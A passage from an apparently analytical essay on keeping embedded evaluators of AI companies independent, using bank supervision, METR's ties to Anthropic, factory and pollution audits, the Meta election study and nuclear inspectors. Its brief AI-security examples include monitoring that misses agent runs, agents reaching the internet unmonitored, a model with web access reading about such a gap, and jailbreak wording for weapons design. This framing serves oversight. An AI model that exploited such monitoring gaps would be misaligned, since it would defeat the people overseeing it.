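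His 27-page report was harsh. Some of those he interviewed thought that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference" and had been less forceful in following up problems as a result. Examiners were afraid of contradicting their superiors, and managers diluted findings through consensus and layers of vetting, as Common Dreams (2014) recounts. CU Times (2014) quotes a passage on how demoralising examiners found it when a bank complained about intrusion and senior management didn't back them. One supervisor described his experience as "regulatory capture", and Beim included the remark. Fed officials asked him to take the phrase out, according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). (ICBA represents small banks, which compete with the ones the Fed was supervising.)

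Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, took them as evidence that the Fed's management had lost track of its priorities. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance, not for any concerns she had raised about a bank.

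The recordings preserve what people said, which Beim could only reconstruct from interviews. But they cover one examiner's time at one bank, and the public heard only excerpts. Beim's review is the stronger evidence about the institution as a whole, because he spoke to many of its staff and because the institution he criticised had hired him.

Beim found that many examiners were reluctant to press the banks, but he and Segarra also describe pressure from the examiners' own managers. An observer can therefore stay independent of the company and still have their findings softened by a director at their own institution who wants the next visit to go ahead. Anyone judging an embedded observer's report should ask who at that institution could change it.

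### METR on its own relationships

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR acknowledges that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the pilot and some smaller judgements.

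METR let any company withdraw silently and was fairly slow to contest redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

Careful assessors ordinarily leave out claims they can't defend, but METR doesn't say whether it was equally strict about flattering claims. If an assessor drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise, its report will favour the company even though each sentence in it is defensible. Avoiding comparisons also keeps readers from learning which company is the least careful, which they may well want to know.

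METR's statement is good evidence that hope of future access already influences AI assessments. It isn't evidence about how months inside a company affect an evaluator, because this was a pilot based mainly on shared models and information. METR may also have been influenced in ways it didn't notice and so couldn't report.

### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators "such as METR" and compared them to the supervisors in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do the job and called the comparison a lie. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics had already attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

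Gyges considers social ties the most serious objection, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants. According to its website, METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

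The best reply to concerns about lost independence is that METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. A thoroughly captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published either judgement. However, readers still can't tell whether METR would have been harsher on a company with which it had less friendly relations.

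The objection about money concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Gyges says that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research institute. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists a $10 million gift to RAND for Canary, a project to test AI systems. METR's *Updates* include an announcement of funding for Canary in 2024, so a link is plausible. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

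METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If that includes the RAND money, RAND's share is about a seventh, and METR could survive without it. These facts are a reasonably good answer to doubts about METR's financial independence, but the rule on its website mentions employees and not shareholders, who also gain when Anthropic looks safe.

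METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these could be worth millions of dollars. Free tokens are justified for testing, because an evaluator has to use a model to test it and would otherwise be paying the company under examination. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them. The amounts are large, judging by how many tokens the attacker used in the theft of March 2026 before METR noticed.

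Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that uses free tokens from several AI companies for its everyday work arguably depends on them a little. METR could largely answer this objection by publishing the value of what it receives and buying the tokens it doesn't use for testing.

Gyges has a stronger argument about staff numbers. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website has since listed 25 technical staff, which is more evaluators than Gyges assumed. But METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

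A small team can investigate one defined question by choosing its evidence well. Amodei's promise was much broader, covering adherence to safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Two or three people can't watch all of that. METR could use the money it has raised to hire more people, but that would take time, and the recruits may come from the same social circle.

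The remaining objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges treats this as the least important point, perhaps because it is obvious. Anthropic made its commitment publicly, so expelling METR after a critical report would be embarrassing. Letting the arrangement lapse a year later would be less embarrassing, and METR's staff presumably know that. A legal right of access would remove this worry.

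It would not remove the others. Gyges contrasts METR with bank regulators, who work for the government and have real powers. The New York Fed's examiners had those powers, and Beim still found them deferential.

Whether METR is a "meaningful check" also depends on what a check has to do. METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but it can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, and has done so more than once. Gyges is right that this falls well short of bank supervision, but wrong to treat it as worthless.

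### Rotation and mixed teams

Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, and their results support this, although the 4% effect is modest. Rotation is more disruptive with embedded observers than with factory auditors, because a new observer has to earn people's trust again and staff may go back to behaving carefully for the first few weeks. Several managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and cheaper. The same would be true in an AI company, where a newcomer may need a month to understand the code.

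A company could instead stagger the observers' replacement. With three observers who each stay for a year, one could leave every four months, and the two who remained would have been there for four and eight months. The newcomer could ask naive questions while the others explained the history. But Short and colleagues found the drop in reported violations when even one member of a team had been to the factory before, so the experienced observers might pass on their assumptions along with their knowledge.

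Rotating observers does little to reduce the influence of hope for future access, because the institution hoping for it stays the same. If an observer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, both companies will also worry about what that person remembers.

The factory study also found that mixed-gender teams reported about 7% more violations than all-male teams, while the difference between mixed and all-female teams was too small to distinguish from chance. All-male teams may have reported fewer violations partly because many factory workers are women, who auditors said talked more openly to other women. An AI company is a different setting, and the study didn't test teams that mixed professions or opinions.

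Teams observing AI companies might benefit more from mixing social circles. If everyone on a team knows the company's safety staff from the same conferences and group houses, adding an ethnographer from that circle won't help much, but adding a former factory inspector or hospital auditor with no friends in the field might. That person would need training, which Short and colleagues found also matters. Two extra courses were associated with a rise in reported violations about as large as the fall associated with a returning auditor. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

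### Outside readers of field notes

A colleague who has never visited the company can read an observer's notes every few weeks and look for signs that the observer is losing independence. The colleague might notice that the observer recorded unread alerts every day in March and none in May, and ask whether the staff had begun reading them or the observer had stopped noticing. Another sign would be the observer writing "we" instead of "the team", as with the television reporters in Iraq.

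Having someone else read the observer's notes is cheap and keeps the observer in place. It also directly addresses observers' tendency to adopt insiders' outlook, which they can hardly detect in themselves. However, the case for it rests mostly on reasoning, and the reader can't see what the observer never wrote down. The reader would also need clearance to see confidential material and would have to keep the observer's promises to the staff.

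The New York Fed's layers of vetting show how people who review an observer's findings can weaken the observer's independence. If reviewers can rewrite findings until everyone agrees, the boldest observation will probably be removed first. It would be safer to let reviewers question the observer and add a dissent, but not delete anything.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. If an observer can publish the evidence, readers can judge it for themselves and need to worry less about the observer's friendships. Field notes about identifiable staff will rarely be publishable, so having a trusted person read them may be the nearest substitute.

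### Declared interests and later jobs

Evaluators already declare some interests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a conflict-of-interest policy, as does METR's website. Open Philanthropy's policy is a useful model because it asks staff who investigate grants to list close friends, romantic partners, former employers and mentors, as well as financial interests. Staff have to update the list once a year, which is too infrequent for an embedded observer, who could make a close friend in a month. A monthly update would make more sense.

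Readers learn little from a general statement that "some staff" have ties. A more useful disclosure would give the number of people on the assessment team who had a close friend or partner at the company or had recently worked there, and say whether any of them worked on the part of the assessment concerning that tie. The team could share the names only with an independent reviewer. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which seems sensible and fairly inexpensive.

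Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and may make people feel they have dealt with it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reviewed the Federal Reserve's policies on capture and warned that weaknesses might make its ethics rules less effective. It is better to keep someone with close ties off the assessment.

A ban on later employment more directly addresses an observer's hope of getting a job with the developer. US law already bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar rule for AI observers would deter some of the few people who can do this work. It would also be hard to impose by contract, since California generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a job. A one-year ban would have little effect on an observer who is willing to wait.

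Observers could be required to report any job discussion with the company at once and stop work on the assessment. Somebody else would then recheck their recent notes and conclusions. Mondaq reports that the GAO found the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, had no process for deciding when to review the papers of examiners who were leaving to join banks it supervised. An AI evaluator could start such reviews now, without a new law or the company's permission, if it had kept the notes.

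## Who decides what is published

An observer can remain independent through months inside a company and still have no say over what is published. The access agreement usually settles who decides, and the observer signs it before going in, when they have the least bargaining power. Readers also need to know the terms, because what they can conclude from a report, or from the lack of one, depends on who could have blocked publication.

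### From veto to free publication

The most restrictive term is a veto, which lets the company block a report for any reason, or by never replying. Under an approval clause, the company must accept the wording before publication, and the observer rewrites disputed passages until it does. For example, OpenAI approved METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it.

A redaction right lets the company remove passages but not block publication of the rest. If the observer can't disclose the cuts, readers may not know that anything is missing. METR was free to comment on the redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

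If the company only has a right to comment, it gets the draft for a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, to point out mistakes and confidential information. The observer then decides what to change. Under free publication, the observer doesn't have to show the company anything before publishing.

| Term | What readers can infer from a report | What readers can infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The observer found this, and the company could live with it | Probably bad news, if they know the study took place |
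| Approval | Both sides could accept these words; the original criticism may have been sharper | Bad news, or a long argument about wording |
| Redaction, with no right to disclose it | The printed findings are real, but worse ones may be missing | Nothing about any topic the report leaves out |
| Redaction, with a right to disclose it | As above, but readers know roughly how much is missing | The company can't block a whole report, so the observer may have lost access or given up |
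| Comment within a deadline | This is the observer's own view, and the company has had a chance to correct it | The observer hasn't finished or chose not to publish |
| Free publication | This is the observer's own view, perhaps with errors the company would have caught | The observer hasn't finished or chose not to publish |

The last two rows assume that the observer isn't afraid of losing access. An observer who hopes to come back may treat the company's comments as instructions, and the right to comment then works much like an approval clause.

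### Ten audits, six reports

Suppose auditors examine ten companies, and each company can veto publication of its audit. Five audits are favourable and five are unfavourable. If four of the companies with unfavourable audits block them, readers see five favourable reports and one unfavourable report. About 17% of the published reports are then unfavourable, compared with 50% of all the audits.

Selective publication misleads people who generalise from the reports, such as a legislator who reads all six and concludes that the industry is in good shape. The same happens when careless companies turn observers away.

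Readers who know that ten audits took place can see that four reports are missing. If companies never block favourable reports, all four must be unfavourable. In practice, some favourable reports also go unpublished. If one of the five favourable reports never comes out because the auditor ran out of money, then five are missing and four of those are unfavourable. A missing report is then a strong warning sign, but readers who assume that every missing report is unfavourable will be unfair to one of those five companies.

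If readers treat silence as bad news, this could in theory force companies to publish. A company with a mildly critical report does better to release it than to be grouped with the worst. The remaining silent companies then look even worse, so the one with the next mildest report has a reason to publish too. Economists call this unravelling. It only works if readers know that an audit happened, so a company that arranges an audit privately can withhold the report without readers noticing. METR's pilot in early 2026 had this weakness because any company could withdraw silently.

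A public register would help outsiders notice when a study is never published, which is part of the reason medical researchers register trials. Before the observer arrives, the company and the observer could post their names, the general question, the expected end date and the publication terms. Ethnographers often change their questions along the way, so they couldn't register everything they plan to look for, but they could still register that the study is taking place.

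Redaction can have the same effect within a single report. If an observer makes ten findings, five of them critical, and the company removes four of the critical ones as confidential, readers see six findings and only one criticism. Disclosing that the company removed four findings, all about monitoring, would correct most of the false impression without revealing any secrets.

### Glacier Metal, the London police and an aid project

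Someone other than management can hold the power to approve a report. Between April 1948 and November 1950, according to Japan's National Diet Library, the psychologist Elliott Jaques studied Glacier Metal, a British engineering company, with the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations. He later left the Tavistock and spent his afternoons at Glacier, where he was accountable to the Works Council rather than the chief executive, according to *Elliott Jacques in the Glacier Project*.

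An AI company could give a similar council, with members from several levels of staff, the right to approve an observer's report. The council might well accept a finding that embarrassed the executives. But it might also agree to leave out a shortcut that all its members take, and outsiders would then learn less than from a report that needed no approval. Adding more groups makes agreement harder. If five groups each independently have a 90% chance of accepting a critical finding, the chance that all five accept it is 59%.

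The Metropolitan Police paid most of the cost of a study that led to a harsh report on the force. It had commissioned the Policy Studies Institute, an independent research body, to study its relations with Londoners. The research cost the force £128,328, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords in an answer printed in Hansard, the parliamentary record. A charity gave another £30,000, so the police paid about 81% of the research costs. The institute paid to publish the report.

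Smith and Gray (1985), in *Police and People in London*, combined surveys of 2,420 Londoners and 1,770 officers with fieldwork in a hostel for young Black people and two years of observing the police. They found that public confidence in the police was fairly high overall but dangerously low among some groups, especially West Indians. They also reported rudeness and racial prejudice among officers, and misconduct in handling evidence, stopping people and using force. The catalogue entry for a radio interview, Learning on Screen's *PSI report on London police* (1983), also lists sexism, drunkenness and bullying. By December 1983 an MP had asked the Home Secretary what the police commissioner had changed since receiving the report (Hansard, 1983).

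So a sponsor can pay about four-fifths of the cost of research without getting the findings it would like. But we can't tell from the report's publication whether the police had no veto or had one and chose not to use it. Blocking the report might have made them look worse than its findings did. More than 4,000 people had answered the surveys, and some would presumably have asked about the results.

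The anthropologist David Mosse, who had worked for 13 years as a consultant on a British aid project for poor farmers in western India, had to defend his right to publish his book about it after he had finished writing. The book rejected the official view that the project had succeeded because of good policy and design. Büscher's *The nuances of development* gives an example from the book. The project was "the jewel in the crown" of British aid in its first phase, when it had little to show. It came to be seen as a failure in its second phase, even though some local results were appearing, because aid policy had changed.

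Mosse sent draft chapters to the people who had worked on the project. The project's field staff broadly supported his account, but a few British consultants and government advisers thought it unfair. Campbell's *The 'problem' of ethics in contemporary anthropological research* recounts that the critics declined to exchange written comments and instead proposed a discussion to reach an agreed version. When Mosse told them some months later that he was going ahead, they asked his publisher to block the book. They also complained to his university and to the Association of Social Anthropologists that he had mishandled consent and that the book would do harm.

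The association replied that it had no remit to judge the dispute. The university held a one-day meeting, to which the objectors brought 56 pages of complaints, but made clear that the meeting could not oblige Mosse to change anything. He used the objections to correct some factual errors and reworded some passages that had given offence, but left his analysis unchanged. The book came out in 2005. Campbell relies heavily on Mosse's version of events, and the objectors might describe them differently.

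Mosse had negotiated consent for the research separately from his consultancy work, which is probably why the book could still be published. In Times Higher Education's *A disquieting clash of culture* (2006), he explains that contracts for British aid consultants restrict the use of information that might "embarrass" the government or its partners. An observer at an AI company shouldn't sign a clause like that, because nearly every failed safety check is embarrassing. Mosse also objects that his critics used ethics codes written to protect vulnerable people from powerful researchers. To prevent a company from using ethics codes this way, an access agreement could state that an accurate finding doesn't count as harm just because it damages the reputation of the company or an executive.

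Simpson (2016), in *Is anthropology legal?*, is more sympathetic to people who object. He had written four pages about how a Hindu movement rebuilt a village after an earthquake in India, and nine years later two of the movement's priests brought him 110 pages of objections. He didn't accept their account, but he argues that anthropologists are too quick to explain objections away as a clash between two ways of understanding knowledge, when the objectors may have a point. He had once shown a man in India a passage he had written about him, expecting him to be pleased, but the man said he had been misquoted and made to look eccentric.

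Simpson also saw how approval can work without a clause requiring it. A researcher who studied the same movement had sent it the editors' correspondence about her chapter for comment, and later apologised to him. He took this as a sign of the relationships people had to maintain to keep their access.

A company should be able to object to an observer's report, but it doesn't need the power to change it. Printing the company's objections next to the findings would let readers compare the two and give the observer a good reason to correct real mistakes before publication. A deadline for comments would also help prevent disputes years later.

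### The Facebook and Instagram election study

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 outside academics study how the two platforms affected the US presidential election. Their publication terms were about as good as researchers could hope for. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* states that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over their papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

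The project also had an independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose job was to observe the collaboration and report publicly on how it went. By the time Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner had attended about 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person, more than 500 hours in all, and had conducted 41 interviews. He also read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents.

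In "Independence by Permission", published in the journal *Science*, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement. He concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

The academics controlled their papers but not the data. To stay independent, they had turned down the chance to become temporary Meta employees, so they never had the raw data on their own computers. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta also didn't allow them to invent new features for the platforms and test whether these reduced polarisation.

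The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. For one paper, the academics had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all, since another team in the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. An embedded observer would have had a better chance of finding out, by hearing what Meta's staff said to one another between the joint meetings.

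Meta also influenced the order of the papers. The first four came largely from experiments that changed what users saw for three months, which found no notable effect on political attitudes. Meta's researchers had told Wagner they expected the smallest effects from these experiments and had recommended finishing them first. There were innocent reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the early headlines were good for Meta, and at least 13 papers were still to come.

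Meta could also describe the results however it liked. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought parts of Clegg's statement went beyond the evidence, and *Science* objected too. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* calls Clegg's argument a straw man, because serious critics don't claim that Meta is the main source of political conflict. The academics did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers were out.

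A more serious dispute began in 2024. An experiment had compared Facebook's usual feed, ranked by an algorithm, with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the paper reporting the experiment didn't mention 63 emergency changes Meta had made to the algorithm around the election, partly to rank untrustworthy news lower. From another Meta dataset, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the changes could have been in force.

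A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the newest-first feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed contained 59. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so changes made from 3 November would have covered a little over half of it. If they cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% and did not affect the newest-first feed, the ordinary algorithm would have averaged about 68 units over the whole experiment, and the gap would have been about 32% instead of 41%. The two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, so this figure is only a guide. It suggests that the paper overstated how well Facebook's ordinary feed filters out untrustworthy sources, but was probably right that it shows less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed.

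Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about the emergency measures and had no control over the paper's conclusions. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the company had announced changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The researchers stood by their overall conclusions. They said they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the result to other periods. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, *Science* ran an editorial about the problem, but its editor thought no correction was needed.

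This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Meta had good reasons to limit false claims about the election, and there is no evidence that it did so to influence the study. But the academics had full control over their text and still published a result that many readers misunderstood, because the company controlled what they were measuring. Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms.

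The same could easily happen in an AI company. Suppose an observer is studying how carefully staff review new permissions for AI agents, and an unrelated incident makes the company double the number of reviewers for three months. The observer could publish everything they wrote during those months and still give a false picture of how the company normally reviews permissions. The access agreement should therefore require the company to supply a dated list of changes to whatever the observer is studying, from some months before the visit until publication. The observer should also decide which findings are published first.

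Good publication terms also last only as long as the study. In *Senator Markey Letter to Meta on Research*, the US senator complained that Meta was not running a similar project for the 2024 election. Bagchi and colleagues say that Facebook hadn't updated the dataset they used since 2022, so even their outside check would be hard to repeat for a later election.

### When an observer should hold something back

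Some findings about AI could do serious damage if published, most clearly those that would help people misuse a model. For example, an observer who learns which wording gets a model to help design a weapon can report that the safeguards failed, and how badly, without publishing the wording.

Observers should usually wait before publishing security problems. Suppose an observer finds that the agents in one test environment can reach the internet unmonitored. Publishing this at once might help an attacker, and a model with web access could read about the gap too. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing, and an observer at an AI company could do the same. Without a deadline, the company might delay publication for years by describing an embarrassing flaw as "not yet fixed".

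Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, since publishing them mainly harms the company and its investors. They still deserve some protection, because a company that expected its training methods to be published would keep the observer out of any meeting where they came up, including meetings about whether those methods are safe.

A company can stretch any of these reasons to cover bad news. Separating a finding from the detail that makes it dangerous helps prevent this. For example, an observer might write that monitoring missed 12% of internal agent runs in May because a named cluster of computers never sent its logs. An attacker could use the cluster's name but would gain little from the percentage, so the report can include the percentage and leave out the name until the company has fixed the fault.

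Sometimes what an observer finds is itself a trade secret. If a company has an unreleased model far ahead of anything its rivals know about, that fact may be both its most valuable secret and the thing the public most needs to know. Editing the observer's report can't both reveal the fact and protect it. The best available solution is probably to let a reviewer whom neither the company nor the observer controls see everything and decide within a few days what can be published. If the company overruled the reviewer, it would have to let the observer say so.

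### Publishing the evidence

Most arguments about publication concern whether a critical verdict will become public. Cotra thinks a public verdict isn't enough. She argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. On this view, investigators should spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence, and should publish that evidence as fully as they can.

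She expects companies to benefit by learning from one another. Competitors find it hard to share safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, so their researchers read each other's public reports. Those reports rarely contain enough detail to copy a method and test it. Publishing more detail conflicts with the case for secrecy, because a description of a monitoring system that lets a rival copy it may also be useful to an attacker. But companies could share a good deal without that problem, such as how many alerts each reviewer handles and how often a second person checks the reviewer's decision.

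Publishing evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. Cotra points out that a catastrophe would harm these scientists as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain than the companies' employees from moving quickly. They might therefore weigh safety against speed differently.

Her third argument is the most relevant to observers whose independence is in doubt. When evaluators announce only a judgement, it is hard to tell the tough ones from the lenient ones. If they also explain what they looked at and how they analysed it, other scientists can spot the lenient ones, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring them.

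Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will want to remove intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be too generous, because METR chose which evidence to include and only its staff know what they left out. She also admits that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie outright.

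An embedded observer has a harder job than METR did, because much of the evidence is notes about people who were promised anonymity. But the observer can still publish how they chose the meetings, which requests the company refused, a blank copy of their form, and the totals. Suppose the observer concludes that a company reviews its launches carefully, and the report shows that reviewers opened the test results in 96 of the 140 reviews observed. A reader who thinks 69% is too low can reject that conclusion without knowing anyone's name.

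The observer's verdict is still worth publishing. Many readers won't know whether 69% is good or bad, and the company's press office will offer its own interpretation. Unless the observer has already given a judgement, most people may hear only the company's.

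## Who appoints, pays and can remove the observer

Even if an observer's terms are excellent, the company may not renew the arrangement after a critical report. In most of the police, corporate and AI cases so far, whoever let the observer in could also have picked someone else or asked the observer to leave. Someone other than the company under observation can hold these powers, as happens in a few industries.

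### Invitation, contract, licence and statute

An observer who comes by invitation depends entirely on the company's goodwill. A contract adds promises, such as a year of access and a month's notice before access ends. If the company breaks them, the observer can sue, but a court is more likely to award money than to order the company to let the observer back into its meetings.

Under a licensing system, the government decides who may work as an observer and can require companies to hire someone from its list. A company can still choose the most agreeable observer on the list and switch to another the next year. A statute can go further and let a public authority send in its own observers whether or not the company agrees.

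| Basis of the observer's position | Who usually chooses the observer | What happens if the company shuts the observer out |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The company | The visit ends |
| Contract | The company, with the observer's agreement | The observer can claim damages but may never get back in |
| Licence | The company, from a government list | The company has to hire another licensed observer or break the law |
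| Statute | A public authority | The authority can punish the company and, in some industries, stop its operations |

The party that chooses the observer doesn't have to be the one that pays. Anthropic chose METR but didn't pay it, and a company could also fund an observer it didn't choose, for example through a fee to a regulator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

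Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and assigned each a random auditor. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't withhold payment or promise more work in return for a good result. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random (a "back-check"), and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers took their own measurements there too, to see how far the auditors' figures were from the truth.

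Under the old system, auditors mostly reported the readings plants needed to pass, and these clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements found 59% over it. The auditors therefore cleared at least 52 of every 59 plants that were breaking the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly only under the new one. That suggests the false reports under the old system were due more to its incentives than to the kind of people it attracted.

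The plants also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The state regulator later adopted random assignment.

Because the changes were introduced together, we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved alone. It might have done little without the back-checks, since an auditor whose readings nobody checks can save a day's work by making them up.

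An AI company that chooses its own observer is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old rules. It can put pressure on evaluators without bribing them, because if it keeps inviting back the ones who were easy to work with, the others will notice. A central fund could remove some of this pressure if each developer paid in according to its size and the fund paid observers the same amount whatever they found.

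The experiment's back-checks are harder to copy, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions but can't repeat a launch meeting to see whether the observer described it fairly. A back-checker could still draw a new sample of agent logs, or interview some of the same staff without having read the first observer's notes.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors who are independent of the company. Suppose only five organisations can do the work and three of them have close friends at the company. The company could no longer choose one of those three itself, but a random draw would still have a 60% chance of picking one.

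The regulator in Gujarat could also order a plant to close, so an honest reading had consequences. An honest report on an AI company may lead to nothing worse than brief bad press, so there is less reason to expect that honest reporting alone would change how the company behaves.

### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants cannot choose or refuse their inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at operating plants since the late 1970s. A site typically has at least two, and the NRC normally reassigns them within seven years. The plants pay fees that cover most of the agency's costs, but the amount doesn't depend on what the inspectors find.

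The inspectors' rights come from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. The plant has to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, once they have identified themselves and met the site's rules on security and radiation. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. (Hospitals could have used a rule like that for the nurse who tipped off a ward round about the hand-washing observers.)

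Even so, the inspectors missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water.

The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. The resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors that kept clogging with acid, but they weren't alarmed. The NRC considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about the state of the lid. In 2006 it admitted this and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

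The inspectors' superiors had hesitated too. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had allowed the delay in large part because of the cost to FirstEnergy.

Davis-Besse is one failure among dozens of plants over several decades, and an inspector who visited once a year might never have heard about the clogged monitors. But although the right of entry gave the inspectors access to the evidence, they didn't recognize it as suspicious. An observer at an AI company with a good reputation could make the same mistake. An outsider reviewing the observer's notes would be more likely to catch it if they had also read notes from other companies.

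### An anthropologist in a synthetic biology centre

Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had no such legal position. In 2006 he joined the new Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), funded by the US National Science Foundation, where biologists and engineers wanted to make living cells easier to design. He led its Human Practices section, which dealt with the ethics, security and wider consequences of the work. He hoped that anthropologists and biologists would change how each other worked.

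Instead, the centre replaced Rabinow as head of the section with the bioengineer Drew Endy. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wrote about the experiment and its rejection in *Designing Human Practices* (2012). They blame the centre's internal politics for much of the failure and say the two sides of the collaboration were never really equals.

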